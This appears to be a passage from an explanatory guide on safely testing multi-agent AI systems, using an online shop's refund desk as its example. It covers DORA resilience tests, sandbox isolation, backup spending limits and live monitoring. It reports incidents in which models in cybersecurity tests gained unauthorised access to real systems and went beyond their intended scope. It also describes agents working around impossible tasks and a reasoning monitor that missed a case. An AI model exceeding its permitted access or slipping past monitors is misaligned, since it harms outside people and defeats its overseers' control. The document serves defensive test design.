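A joint exercise could find it. Both companies would connect test copies of their systems, use dummy cards, and agree on which faults to inject and who may stop the exercise. They could put a shared case number on every request and synchronise their clocks, so that each could trace the sequence of events without seeing the other's internal records. Getting the card company to take part is harder, because it has thousands of customers and little reason to run an exercise with each one.

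Financial regulation provides a partial model. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The tests can include performance tests, end-to-end tests and rehearsals of particular scenarios.

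Regulators also select some financial firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Specialists imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems. The tests can include outside technology suppliers, and several firms can share one test of a common supplier. Agent systems need a similar arrangement, in which one test can serve many customers.

However, penetration tests are designed to find ways an attacker could get in or cause damage, not to find out whether two non-malicious systems would keep triggering each other after a timeout. DORA's performance and scenario tests could cover that loop, but only if a firm chooses to include it. The law has no specific test for cascades among language-model agents. DORA would not require any testing by the online shop, which is not a financial firm. Even if the shop's card company is subject to the law, the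 shop has no general right to see the company's test results.

### When the test causes the damage

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured cybersecurity tests had let its models gain unauthorised access to real outside systems. Correcting the configuration would not remove the risk from every test. In a separate exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

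The refund desk is a much less dangerous setting, and its agents have no instructions to attack anything. But during a test they could still email real customers, pay out real money or leave false notes in the live system's memory.

The first precaution is to isolate the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests allow no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model, and the team must check this before every evaluation. At the refund desk, the team could check by having a program in the sandbox try to contact a harmless server that the shop owns, and not start the test if the message arrives.

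Anthropic recommends that the agent's instructions list the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as rules ("You should not access the internet") instead of facts ("You do not have internet access"). An agent that discovers a stated fact is false may start to doubt what else is real. A rule still applies if someone has set up the sandbox wrongly.

Another rule is to confirm that a task has a permitted solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. Fault injection can deliberately make a task impossible, such as issuing a refund when the database is down, so each test needs an acceptable way for the agent to stop. The records agent's instructions should say that it may hand the case to a person, and the grading should count that as a good result.

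The table gives each action a harmless substitute and a limit that still holds if the substitute fails.

| Action | Substitute in the test | Backup limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | An imitation payments tool, and later a real card that the shop owns | The test account contains only £500. |
| Email a customer | Dummy customers with addresses that the shop controls | The mail server rejects all other addresses. |
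| Change an order | A copy of the database that the team can restore | The test login cannot change the live database. |
| Write a note | A separate copy of shared memory | The test desk cannot write to live memory. |
| Call a paid model or tool | A separate account | The system checks a fixed call limit before each call. |

An account with £500 in it is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to spend no more than £500. The team should log the amount each agent tries to pay, or the limit could hide an attempted £4,500 refund. The team should also check dummy names, because a made-up company or customer may share a name with a real one.

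Live monitoring should cover agents' actions as well as their explanations. Anthropic tried new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run, but the monitors missed one of the incidents because they relied on the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour. For the shop, an attempted payment to an unknown account should end the test, whatever reason the agent gives.

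Reviewing logs afterwards is useful but slower, and it depends on knowing which logs to search. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth the following month in transcripts the first search had missed. A list of every test environment with outside access, made before testing begins, would make the search much easier.

### Whether to experiment on the live system

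The case for testing agents live, as with chaos experiments, is that live tests are more realistic. AISI had enabled internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic says that building alignment evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a system may keep running.

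The case against live testing is that agents can take actions that can't be undone, and these can affect people who never agreed to take part. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its incident. It resumed most of them after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

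Different faults can be tested in different settings. If the payments server independently blocks excessive and repeated refunds, a short database delay or an unavailable policy agent should, at worst, make some customers wait. Those faults are reasonable to test in a small live trial once the desk has passed the same tests in isolation. A wrong order total or a false refund rule can directly cause a wrong payment or an unfair refusal, so it should be tested in an isolated copy or a shadow deployment.

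Live monitoring alone can also test the sandbox's predictions, because real faults happen anyway. Suppose sandbox tests predict that 95% of refunds will be correct when the database is slow, but an audit of 400 live refunds from slow afternoons finds that only 88% were. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, unless most of the errors came from a single afternoon or one bad note in memory. The team should then look for what the sandbox lacked, starting with shared quotas, old notes in memory and the reactions of outside companies.
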